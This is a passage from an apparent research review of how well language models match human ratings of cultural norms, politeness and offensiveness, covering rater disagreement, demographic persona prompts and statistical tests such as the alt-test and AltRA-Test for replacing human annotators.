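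The models also had trouble with changes over time. Eriksson and colleagues asked them to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier, then compared the implied changes in 26 societies with the changes measured between an older survey and the new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65% of scenarios, and the other three models did so for 46% to 52%. Always predicting that norms had become more permissive would have been right for 56%.

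### When simulated countries look too different

Some researchers have a model play many individual respondents instead of estimating an average, which can exaggerate the differences between countries. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) had four open models simulate 300 people per country answering questions about values and personality. They measured how far each country's distribution of answers was from the average distribution, as a percentage of the same distance for real people. The simulated distance was 184% to 501% of the real one when the prompt specified only the country, and 14% to 59% when it also included a detailed invented biography.

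These percentages aren't directly comparable with compression. When Chae and colleagues moved the real distributions 20% closer to the average, their measure fell to 62% on the values questions, so it shrinks roughly with the square of the distance from the average. A compression of 0.47 would be about 22% on their measure.

The two sets of results can both be right. Suppose that 300 simulated Kenyans all answer 2 and 300 simulated Germans all answer 3. The averages are only one point apart, but the distributions don't overlap, so the countries look completely different. Simulated respondents tend to agree with each other more than humans do. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found that the most accurate model reproduced only half of the human spread within countries, and 11% of it in Nigeria.

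The flattening with detailed biographies may come from the method, because Chae and colleagues drew the biographies' attributes from the same list for every country. This would make the countries more alike whichever model answered. They also warn that their measure ignores direction. Two countries could swap places without changing the score, just as Model 2 in the invented example has a perfect compression score but the wrong order.

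### NormAd and the problem with its neutral label

An earlier test used written customs instead of ratings. For *NORMAD*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 turn etiquette rules for 75 countries into about 2,600 short stories. The rules came from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource. In one story, Sarah eats with her left hand at a friend's home. The model being tested answers "yes", "no" or "neutral" to whether this is acceptable. With each story, it gets either the rule itself, the country plus a general value such as hygiene, or only the country.

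Given only the country, the best models were right 51% to 56% of the time. These models are now old, but newer ones don't seem much better at first sight. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) reported 56% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 65% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Singh and colleagues argue that the neutral stories make these scores misleading. A story is neutral if it is paired with an irrelevant rule. In an example from the original dataset, Alex shares lunch with a friend who arrives unexpectedly, and the rule is that guests may compliment the food whether or not they like it. A model given only "Mexico" can't identify the rule that is supposed to be irrelevant, so "yes" is a sensible answer.

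Neutral stories make up 30% of the collection, and Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled none of them correctly when it saw only the country. Its overall score of 65% therefore means it labelled about 94% of the other stories correctly. When Singh and colleagues allowed only "yes" or "no" on the non-neutral stories, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy, averaged over acceptable and unacceptable acts, was about 78%. Both figures are much higher than the models' overall scores.

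These results still don't show that the models have learned how countries differ, because general good manners are enough to answer many of the stories. Singh and colleagues didn't test the models without naming a country. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) made that comparison on the yes-or-no stories only, and GPT-5 scored 59% without the country and 54% with it. Both scores are surprisingly low compared with the later ones, perhaps because of the prompt or the scoring, but they give no sign that naming the country helped.

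Models also tend to do better on etiquette tests for Western countries. In Rao and colleagues' tests, the strongest models did better on English-speaking countries than on African and Islamic ones. *Cultural Compass* (2026) used NormAd's rules to check models' replies in conversation and found fewer violations for countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea. In *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025), five models had to choose replies in a style that people in a given country would accept. They averaged 64% for the United States and the Netherlands and 49% for India, although, judging by the percentages, there were only 48 conversations per country.

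A stricter test would present the same story twice, set in two countries where the correct answers differ, and give credit only if the model got both right. For example, the story could describe someone eating with their left hand, once in India and once in Canada. A model that always gave the same answer for both countries would score zero.

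## Disagreement among raters and differences between groups

Suppose ten people rate two emails for politeness from 1 (very rude) to 5 (very polite). All ten give the first email a 3, while five give the second a 1 and five give it a 5. Both emails average 3, so a model that returns 3 for both predicts the averages perfectly, even though half the raters found the second email very rude and none found the first very rude. A company that used only these ratings to decide which emails need a second look before they go out could not tell the two apart.

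### Why raters disagree

Raters can disagree for at least four reasons, which call for different responses.

| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Someone clicks 5 without reading the email | Ask the same person to rate it again later |
| Ambiguous wording | "Nice of you to join us" may be a welcome or a dig at a latecomer | Ask raters what they think the writer meant |
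| Missing context | "Call me" is normal from a close colleague but abrupt from a new client | Say who sent the email and why |
| Different norms | Two people read an email the same way, but only one minds the swearing | See whether they still disagree after the other checks |

A model can't learn anything useful from careless ratings. Ambiguity and missing context are worth predicting because the writer can fix them, but writing the email more clearly won't remove disagreement that comes from different norms. Most datasets contain one rating per person per text and no explanation, so researchers usually can't tell which of these causes led raters to disagree.

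Researchers can at least limit the effect of carelessness. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) counted a text as disputed only if at least two raters departed from the majority. If each of five raters has a 5% chance of clicking the wrong answer, at least one will do so on 23% of texts, but two or more will on only 2%. The paper also cites several analyses that found that most disagreement has systematic causes.

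A text's general features do little to predict whether people will disagree about it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested six such features and found a clear effect only for length, with more disagreement about longer texts. The cause is unclear, since a longer text gives people more to skip, misread or object to.

### How groups differ in POPQUORN

The POPQUORN dataset links 45,000 annotations to the demographics of the 1,484 people who made them. Of these, 506 rated the politeness of emails, 262 rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, and the others answered reading questions or rewrote emails. Pei and Jurgens used regressions to estimate how ratings of the same text differ by gender, race, age and education. The table shows some of these differences in scale points, calculated from their regression coefficients.

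| Comparison | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters compared with White raters | +0.13 | +0.29 |
| Asian raters compared with White raters | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Hispanic raters compared with White raters | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Women compared with men | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| College degree compared with high school | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Ages 60–64 compared with 18–25 | +0.25 | +0.31 |

Black raters found the same emails more polite than White raters did, but the same comments more offensive. Neither group was harsher in general, so a correction that suits one question would be wrong for the other. Offensiveness ratings did not differ statistically significantly between men and women or between education levels.

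These differences are small compared with the disagreement within each group. By a rough estimate, individual ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of about one point. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black rater would find a comment more offensive than a randomly chosen White rater about 58% of the time.

The regressions also make the differences look more certain than they are. They account for some texts being more offensive than others, but not for some people being stricter than others. Each person supplied about 50 ratings, so a few strict people can shift the result for a whole group. This may explain the uneven results for age. Compared with the youngest raters, people in their late fifties rated comments the same, those aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points more offensive, and those over 65 only 0.12 points more.

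Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found that a single demographic attribute could explain at most 2.6% of the disagreement about the same text in POPQUORN, and at most 6.2% across the three datasets they used. Pairs of raters from the same group and pairs from different groups agreed at nearly the same rate, with a difference of at most 3.1 percentage points. However, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) linked polarised ratings to the raters' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it examined.

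### Comparing distributions instead of averages

A group's average rating can hide disagreement within the group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that angrily criticises politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men rated its offensiveness 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups averaged 2.5, but the women disagreed much more than the men.

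To compare a model's ratings with the women's, we need the distance between the two distributions. The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each movement counts as the share of ratings moved times the number of points they move along the scale. We can calculate it from the share of ratings at or below each point. The table does this for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that was told to answer as a woman.

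| | 1 | 2 or less | 3 or less | 4 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Model answering as a woman | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Difference | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The differences add up to 1.30 scale points. The largest possible distance on this scale is 4, so Occhipinti and colleagues convert the total to a similarity score of 1 − 1.30/4, or about 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match. The persona moved the model's average rating from 3.5 to 1.2, far past the women's average of 2.5.

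For the two emails at the start, a model that assigns all its probability to a rating of 3 has a distance of 0 from the first email's ratings and 2 from the second's, so the measure captures a difference that the average ratings don't show.

The distance score works poorly when very few people have rated a text. Suppose a group's opinions are spread evenly from 1 to 5, but only one member rated the text. A model that reproduces the even spread will be an average distance of 1.6 from that one rating. A model that predicts only 3s will be an average distance of 1.2 from it, and so will score better even though it shows no disagreement. POPQUORN often has just one Black or Asian rater per text. For these groups, the score is better evidence of whether a model's ratings are centred in the right place than of whether they capture disagreement within the group.

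### Whose ratings models match by default

For each text in POPQUORN, Sun and colleagues compared nine models' ratings with the average rating from each group of raters. When the models weren't given a persona, their ratings of both politeness and offensiveness were closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. Most models' politeness ratings were also slightly closer to women's than to men's.

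Part of the racial gap comes from the number of raters in each group. A comment in POPQUORN has about seven White raters and one Black rater. A single rating is a much noisier estimate of a group's opinion than an average of seven, so even an unbiased model would seem to match Black raters less well.

The same problem affects a finding by Pei and Jurgens. White raters' averages correlated at 0.66 with scores from an earlier project, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. Pei and Jurgens inferred that the earlier raters were probably mostly White. But group size alone could explain almost the whole gap. Even if every group held the same opinions, the low agreement between individual raters would produce correlations of about 0.65 for an average of seven ratings and 0.41 for a single rating.

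Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this problem in a study of 23 open models. Eleven were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and twelve were instruction-tuned models, which developers had trained further to follow requests. All the base models and most or all of the instruction-tuned ones matched White raters best. On average, similarity to White raters exceeded similarity to Black raters by 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones, or about 0.36 and 0.19 scale points. Equalising the number of raters shrank the gaps, but the order of the groups stayed the same for the instruction-tuned models and most of the base models. The models also matched college-educated raters best, and matched men and women about equally.

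Other datasets give less consistent results. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on about 220,000 annotations from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech. Only the gap between White and Black raters appeared in all five. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with women's in four datasets and with men's in the fifth.

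These correlations also used group averages, but Alipour and colleagues avoided the problem of group size in a second analysis, which predicted whether a model would give exactly the same label as an individual rater. Gender, ethnicity and the choice of dataset explained very little, with a pseudo-R² of 0.015 (roughly the share of variation explained). The figure rose to 0.213 when they added the rater's own label, how much people disagreed about the text, how sensitive the rater was compared with others, and how closely the rater agreed with their own group.

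Some of that increase was unavoidable, because when people give five different ratings, a single answer can match at most one. The racial gap grew slightly after adjustment for the added factors, so those factors don't explain it. If a model matches 60% of White raters' labels, the coefficients imply that it matches about 58% of Black raters' labels before the adjustment and 57% after it.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, also compared models' labels with those of individual raters, using three models, three prompts and four datasets. The models agreed more often with White raters on POPQUORN's two tasks, but more often with non-White raters on a set of social media posts rated for toxicity. The paper expresses differences between groups as probabilities, where 0.5 means that a model is equally likely to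 agree with either group, and all of them were between 0.46 and 0.55. If a model matches 60% of one group's labels, a value of 0.55 means that it matches about 65% of the other's. How much raters disagreed about a text was by far the best predictor of whether a model would agree with them.

Brown and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers need not worry much about underrepresenting particular groups. Their analysis puts all non-White raters in one category, although Black and Hispanic raters in POPQUORN differed from White raters in opposite directions on offensiveness. It also counts only exact matches, so a model that misses by one point is scored the same as one that misses by four. A small systematic error, such as rating comments 0.3 points below Black raters, also matters more for averages than for single ratings, because averaging reduces random error but not systematic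 error. A model could therefore pass a replacement test for one group and fail it for another.

Overall, the evidence better supports the view that models match Black raters slightly less well on offensiveness than the view that they generally side with majority groups. The evidence on age and income is weaker. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* had 11 models estimate how many people would agree with various rules of thumb, and compared their answers with those of 100 people. Nine models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people in their thirties. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, and the other three to the lowest income group. With only 100 people, some of these groups must have been very small.

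### Whether persona prompts help

A persona prompt can correct a mismatch between a model's ratings and a group's only if the model has learned how that group's ratings differ and adjusts its own by the right amount. Naming a country in the prompt has often failed to produce the right adjustment, and naming a gender or race has had similar problems.

When Sun and colleagues named a group in the prompt, GPT-3.5 got better at predicting Black raters' judgements of offensiveness, but GPT-4 didn't. Both got worse at predicting Black raters' judgements of politeness. Some models often refused to answer, especially when the prompt mentioned Black people.

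Adding more detail doesn't reliably solve this. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested five small open models with every combination of the available attributes. They measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no persona, and naming the rater's race cut DeepSeek's agreement from 0.244 to 0.101. For offensiveness, race was the only attribute that helped, and only in some models.

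The results were better for toxicity, where four models improved with their best combination of attributes. Mistral's agreement rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt included LGBTQ status and political affiliation. But that dataset has eight attributes, which give 255 combinations, and the best of 255 will usually beat a single baseline partly by luck. Testing many combinations also makes the politeness result more convincing, because for four of the models, none of the 31 combinations beat the plain prompt.

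Kamruzzaman and colleagues also report that agreement peaks with one to three attributes and falls when the prompt includes all of them. Luck may contribute here too, since there are 56 ways to choose three attributes out of eight but only one way to include all eight.

Occhipinti and colleagues ran the most informative test, because they measured both how a persona changed the ratings and how the group actually differed. They used 43,402 ratings of politeness, offensiveness and the intimacy of tweets, and gave the models personas with one or two attributes. Personas improved the match with the human ratings for 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, they helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two.

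Despite this even split, results differed widely between groups. For offensiveness, asking an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074 on average, or about 0.3 scale points. Similarity fell by 0.035 for both women and Asian raters, and by 0.087 for Black women. Similarity to White raters and to men rose slightly across the three tasks. For politeness, personas didn't reduce similarity to any of the minority groups.

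The table shows how far each group's average rating differed from the average of all raters, and how far the persona moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings. Both are converted to points on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Task and persona | Real difference | Change caused by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Offensiveness, White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Offensiveness, woman | +0.01 | +0.16 |
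| Politeness, Black | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Politeness, White | 0.00 | +0.20 |

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that personas trigger stereotypes. The result for women supports this, since the persona raised the models' offensiveness ratings even though women's ratings were almost the same as everyone's. But exaggeration alone can't explain why the persona made the models match Black raters less well. A model that started at the average of all raters would be 0.21 points too low for Black raters, and moving up by 0.32 points would leave it only 0.11 points too high.

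Whether a persona brought a model closer to human ratings also depended on how the model rated without one. On offensiveness, personas tended to raise the instruction-tuned models' ratings, moving them further from the human ones. On politeness, the models' average rating was 2.5 and people's was 3.3, so almost any persona that raised the ratings improved the match. Only 5 of the 11 personas moved the politeness ratings in the direction that the group actually differed. A persona can therefore improve the match by offsetting a model's general harshness, even if it doesn't capture how the group rates. To check for this, a user can first correct the model's overall level with human ratings and then test whether the persona still helps.

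Larger models didn't benefit more from personas in this study, but the largest one tested had 70 billion parameters. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on offensiveness ratings for three age groups. Confidence intervals based on the model's ratings contained the group's true value 13.3% of the time with a persona and 11.7% without one. Correcting the estimates with a sample of human ratings raised this to 95%.

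Wang and colleagues found more benefit from demographic information when they averaged the predictions. They describe each rating as the sum of three parts:

rating = general view of the text + group difference + personal difference

Demographics can help predict the first two parts but not the third. Averaging shrinks the personal part but keeps the group difference, so an improvement can show up in averages even when it can't be seen in individual predictions.

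The models predicted whether each rater would call a text offensive. Without training, adding the rater's demographics and asking the model to reason about them barely changed its accuracy for individual raters, from 0.587 to 0.588. But the mean squared error in predicting the share of raters who found a text offensive fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

Some of this gain may have nothing to do with demographics. Without demographic information, the prompt is identical for every rater, so a model that answers consistently will predict that either 0% or 100% of people find the text offensive. Any information that makes the answers vary will produce less extreme shares, which are usually closer to the truth. Assigning each rater a random person's demographics would show how much of the gain comes from variation alone.

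### Predicting how much people will disagree

A company may need to know only whether many people will dislike an email, not which groups they belong to. Sampling the model's rating repeatedly, or reading the probability it assigns to each digit, gives a distribution of ratings. This distribution shows how much the model's own answer varies, which may not match how much people disagree. The company can instead ask the model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each rating.

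Ni and colleagues compared percentages stated by a model with percentages estimated by sampling its answers repeatedly, using hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot replies. In 120 matched comparisons, stated percentages were closer to the real share of raters 92.5% of the time on randomly chosen texts and 98.3% on disputed ones. Sampling was usually better at identifying the majority answer.

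The comparison put sampling at some disadvantage, because the model was prompted for the most likely human label. If 60% of people would say "yes", a model that followed the prompt correctly would answer "yes" all ten times. A better test would prompt for the answer of one randomly chosen person each time. Even so, treating repeated answers to the usual kind of prompt as a spread of opinion is likely to underestimate disagreement.

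Ni and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps models predict disagreement. Ordinary chat models did better when they wrote out their reasoning first. But models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose training rewards correct answers to problems such as mathematics, did worse than ordinary models in 82% of comparisons on disputed texts. In a sample of responses that Ni and colleagues read, the DeepSeek-R1 models' reasoning usually treated the rating instructions as something everyone would apply the same way, while the ordinary models' reasoning took people's different backgrounds into account.

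On disputed texts, models that stated percentages without seeing examples missed the real share of raters by an average of 26 percentage points without reasoning, 21 with reasoning, and 25 for the DeepSeek-R1 family. Someone who answered "50%" every time would have missed by at most 17 points, because Ni and colleagues chose texts on which the minority made up at least a third of raters. The models' main problem was therefore failing to detect that these texts were disputed. Always answering "50%" would be useless on ordinary texts, where people mostly agree.

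Human ratings helped more than reasoning did in several of the tests. On randomly chosen posts rated for hate speech, a small model trained on the shares of raters who chose each label was off by 11.5 points, compared with 13.5 for the best language model. But this training requires several ratings for each of thousands of texts.

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a more favourable result on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another: long reasoning generally brought models' answers closer to the human distribution. To find out why, the researchers gave models reasoning written by other models. The reasoning almost entirely determined which answer ranked highest, but the shape of the distribution depended mostly on the model receiving it. Reasoning may therefore help a model choose an answer without helping it estimate how many people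 would choose another.

The Learning with Disagreements shared task is a competition in which teams predict either the distribution of ratings or each person's rating. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. It had no politeness task, but judging sarcasm and irony, like judging politeness, depends on what a reader thinks the writer meant.

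For sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6, the winning system's average earth mover's distance from the human distribution was 0.75 points, compared with 1.17 for predicting the most common distribution every time. The system improved less on the baseline when predicting individual raters' irony labels, getting 28.9% wrong, compared with 31.6% for always choosing the most common label.

The three best systems predicted each person's rating and then pooled the predictions into a distribution. The winner gave a language model as many of a person's earlier ratings as possible. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographics made almost no difference. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up, which used ten examples per person. Demographics, particularly nationality and ethnicity, did help some of the smaller models that teams trained themselves.

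A rater's earlier ratings probably help more than age and gender because they show directly whether the person is strict or tends to take remarks literally, while age and gender give only weak hints. But this method works only for people who have already rated something. Every rater in the competition's test had also appeared in its training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict the ratings of someone new.

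## Tests of whether a model can replace a human rater

Suppose a model's labels match the majority label on 70% of a company's emails. To tell whether the model could replace its human raters, the company also needs to know how often a typical rater matches the majority. The model looks better than a typical rater if that figure is 60%, but much worse if it is 90%.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, show that accuracy can be misleading. GPT-4o matched the majority on only 38% of items when choosing among 16 kinds of relation between two words, and on 68% when picking the better of two chatbot conversations or calling a tie. Yet it passed their replacement test on the first task and failed on the second, even though they applied a more lenient standard to the second. This is mostly because human raters agreed with each other less often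 on the first task. Two raters agreed on 33% of the word pairs and 66% of the conversations. The second dataset was also smaller, which makes passing harder.

Measuring each person's accuracy against the majority only partly solves the problem, because the person's own vote helps decide the majority. A fair comparison has to leave that vote out.

### Leaving out one rater at a time

The Alternative Annotator Test, or alt-test, makes this comparison. It needs at least three people who have rated the same items, and it has six steps:

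1. Leave out one rater. For each item, measure how close that rater and the model each come to the remaining raters. For categories, the measure is the share of remaining raters who chose the same label. For numbers, it is the root mean squared distance from their ratings.
2. Calculate two advantage probabilities: the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
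3. Subtract a cost allowance, ε, from the rater's share, because a model is cheaper and faster than a person.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the reduced share. If it is, the model beats this rater.
5. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the results for the number of tests.
6. Pass the model if it beats at least half of the raters.

The table applies the first two steps to the five invented emails used earlier to illustrate correlation and error. The last three columns show whether the model or a human rater came closer to the other two raters.

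| Email | A | B | C | Model | A or model | B or model | C or model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Model | B | Tie |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Tie | Model | C |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Tie | B | C |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | A | Tie | Model |

For email 2, leaving out A means comparing A's rating and the model's with B's 2 and C's 3. The model's rating of 3 is √((1² + 0²)/2), or 0.71, away from them. A's rating of 1 is √((1² + 2²)/2), or 1.58, away, so the model is closer. Across the five emails, the model is at least as close as A on 60%, and A is at least as close as the model on 80%. When B or C is left out instead, the model is at least as close as that rater on 40% of the emails, and the rater is at least as close as the model on 80%.

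The model does badly because its ratings are 1.2 points too high on average. If we subtract 1.2 from each rating, it scores 60% against A's 40%, 40% against B's 60%, and 60% against C's 40%. Its correlation with the consensus is 0.94 with or without this correction, so the alt-test detects an error that correlation does not.

Five emails are far too few for the remaining steps, so suppose a better model and three raters have each rated 100 emails. For each email, let *d* be 1 if only the rater is closer, −1 if only the model is closer, and 0 for a tie. The test statistic is:

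*t* = (average of *d* − ε) / (*s*/√*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of *d* and *n* is the number of emails. With an allowance of 0.1, the results might look like this:

| Rater left out | Model closer | Rater closer | Tie | Model's share | Rater's share | *p*-value | Threshold | Model beats rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 22 | 12 | 66 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.0004 | 0.009 | Yes |
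| A | 20 | 15 | 65 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.006 | 0.018 | Yes |
| B | 15 | 15 | 70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.036 | 0.027 | No |

The thresholds come from the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which keeps the expected share of wins that are false at 5% or less. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*th of *m* with (*i*/*m*) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*). The model beats two of the three raters, a win rate of 0.67, so it passes.

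A win only shows that the model is not worse than the rater by more than the allowance, ε. The model could be slightly worse, equal or far better. For example, the model and rater B are equally good, yet the uncorrected *p*-value is below 0.05, and with 300 emails and the same shares the model would clearly beat B. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which used the alt-test to check a model's labels for patterns inside other language models, calls a model that passed the test "statistically indistinguishable" from its human raters. The alt-test can't show that, because a model that agreed with the group much more than any person does would also pass.

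Whether a model passes also depends heavily on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more and are more reliable. In their data, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Researchers who choose the allowance after seeing the results can therefore make almost any model pass or fail.

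Calderon and colleagues used these recommended values to test six models, all now old, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. Results also varied by the quality being rated. In one dataset, experts judged replies to questions from queer teenagers on ten qualities. Every model passed on sensitivity, none passed on four others, and only one or two passed on each of the remaining five. A company that wants ratings of both politeness and warmth would therefore need to test a model on each separately.

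Ties can let a poor model pass when most items get the same rating. In one set of ratings of how consistent summaries were with their source, the majority score was 5 out of 5 for 89% of the summaries. A model that always answered 5 would pass. The only model that passed on this quality without being given examples, the small Mistral-v3, was also the only one that gave 5 about as often as people did. Most workplace emails are probably polite, so a test of politeness ratings could have the same flaw. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each item in inverse proportion to how common its majority label is.

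### What the best possible model would answer

Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model gives each item the mean of the raters' scores when the test measures squared distance, and the majority label when it measures matching labels. Either model would have an advantage probability of 1 against every rater.

When ratings are numbers, their mean has a smaller total squared distance from them than any other value, including any one person's rating. Leaving that person out doesn't change the total for their rating, since its distance from itself is zero, and can only reduce the mean's total. The mean is therefore at least as close to everyone else's ratings as that person's rating is.

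This makes the alt-test a poor guide when disagreement among raters matters. Suppose five people rate an email 1 and five rate it 5. If we leave out someone who rated it 1, that person's distance from the other nine is 2.98, while a model that answers 3 has a distance of 2. The same holds for someone who rated it 5, so the model scores better than all ten people even though none of them rated the email 3.

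Labels work the same way. Suppose seven of ten people call an email polite and three call it impolite. A model that always labels it "polite" ties with the seven and beats the three, for a perfect score. A model that matches the raters' split by choosing "polite" at random 70% of the time loses whenever it chooses "impolite" and the left-out rater chose "polite". This happens 21% of the time, so it scores 0.79, lower than the model that ignores the disagreement.

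For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items that a single rater flagged, or to raters from minority groups. These changes protect minority views only if researchers already know which views to protect, and the model still gives one answer per item.

### A test for scattered ratings

The alt-test runs a separate test for each rater, so each rater must judge at least 30 items for the *t*-test to be reliable. Many datasets spread their ratings across too many people for this. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each judged 10 pairs of texts, and the individual tests had so little statistical power that the win rate was uninformative. The paper reports only the average advantage probability, which has no pass-or-fail threshold.

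Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published a test in November 2026 that avoids the problem. Their team includes all three inventors of the alt-test. AltRA-Test needs several ratings per item but doesn't need to know who gave them. It works by resampling:

1. Draw a new sample of items from the dataset, with repeats allowed, until it is as large as the original.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human ratings at random. These form the human panel.
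3. Copy the panel, and replace one randomly chosen rating with the model's. This forms the mixed panel.
4. Calculate an agreement coefficient, usually Krippendorff's alpha, for the human panels and for the mixed panels across all items.
5. Subtract the human agreement from the mixed agreement, and add a margin for the loss that the user will accept.
6. Repeat the whole procedure several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

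The margin depends on how much people disagree:

margin = *c* × (3/*k*) × (1 − human agreement)

Here *k* is the panel size, normally 3, and *c* is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the user will accept. Omar and colleagues recommend setting *c* to 0.1. For Scruples, the collection of anecdotes with votes on who was in the wrong, human agreement was 0.38, so the margin is 0.1 × (1 − 0.38) = 0.062 and agreement may fall no lower than 0.318.

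The model may be further from people than this suggests. A panel of three has three pairs of ratings, and two of them include the model. If the model uses each category about as often as people do, a fall of 0.062 in the whole panel's agreement means a fall of 0.062 × 3/2, or 0.093, in those two pairs. On Scruples, where people agree with each other at 0.38, a model could agree with them at about 0.29 and still be at the edge of passing. The factor of 3/*k* keeps this standard the same for larger panels, where replacing one rater affects a smaller share of the pairs.

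Omar and colleagues checked AltRA-Test on simulated raters, for which they knew the correct answers. With 200 items, models that made fewer errors than people passed 98% of the time, and those that made more passed about 1% of the time. AltRA-Test did better on this measure than the alt-test when both could run on the same data.

One real dataset, of photographs with known contents, allowed a similar check. An average person labelled 94% of the photographs correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This check isn't possible for social ratings, because they have no correct answer apart from what people think.

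### Results for social judgements

Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can handle every medium, so there were 201 pairs of model and dataset. With the default prompt, which asks for reasoning before the answer, models passed in 71 pairs (35%). When each model used its best of up to five prompting methods, they passed in 95 (47%).

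The higher figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best prompt using the same items as the test. A model that should fail, but has a 5% chance of passing by luck, would have up to a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. Taking the majority answer over three prompts, a single method fixed in advance, gave 83 passes.

The table shows the five text datasets closest to ratings of manners and offence. The fourth column is human agreement minus the margin, and the fifth is the highest agreement any of the 11 models achieved in a mixed panel with the default prompt.

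| Dataset | What people judged | Human agreement | Lowest acceptable agreement | Best mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| EPIC | Irony | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Scruples | Who was in the wrong | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Severity of hate speech | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| ConvAbuse | Severity of abuse aimed at chatbots | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

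With their best prompts, nine of the 11 models passed the test for irony, four passed for conversational safety and three for abuse. No model passed the test for hate speech with the default prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro's mixed panels averaged 0.50 on hate speech, above the lowest acceptable figure, but the result varied too much between resamples to rule out a fall below that figure.

On Scruples, three Gemini models raised agreement to between 0.43 and 0.45, which implies that they agreed with people at roughly 0.46 to 0.49, more than people agreed with each other. The six open models, all small, lowered agreement to between 0.08 and 0.27, well below what the margin allows. The anecdotes and verdicts come from a public forum, though, so some models may have seen them in training.

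None of the 20 datasets covers politeness. POPQUORN's politeness ratings would suit the test, since they have several raters per email and an alpha of 0.43, which would give a margin of 0.057. The results for irony and abuse are weak evidence of how models would do on politeness, because success depended far more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt. For example, all 11 text models passed the test on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none passed it on the persuasiveness of arguments with the default prompt.

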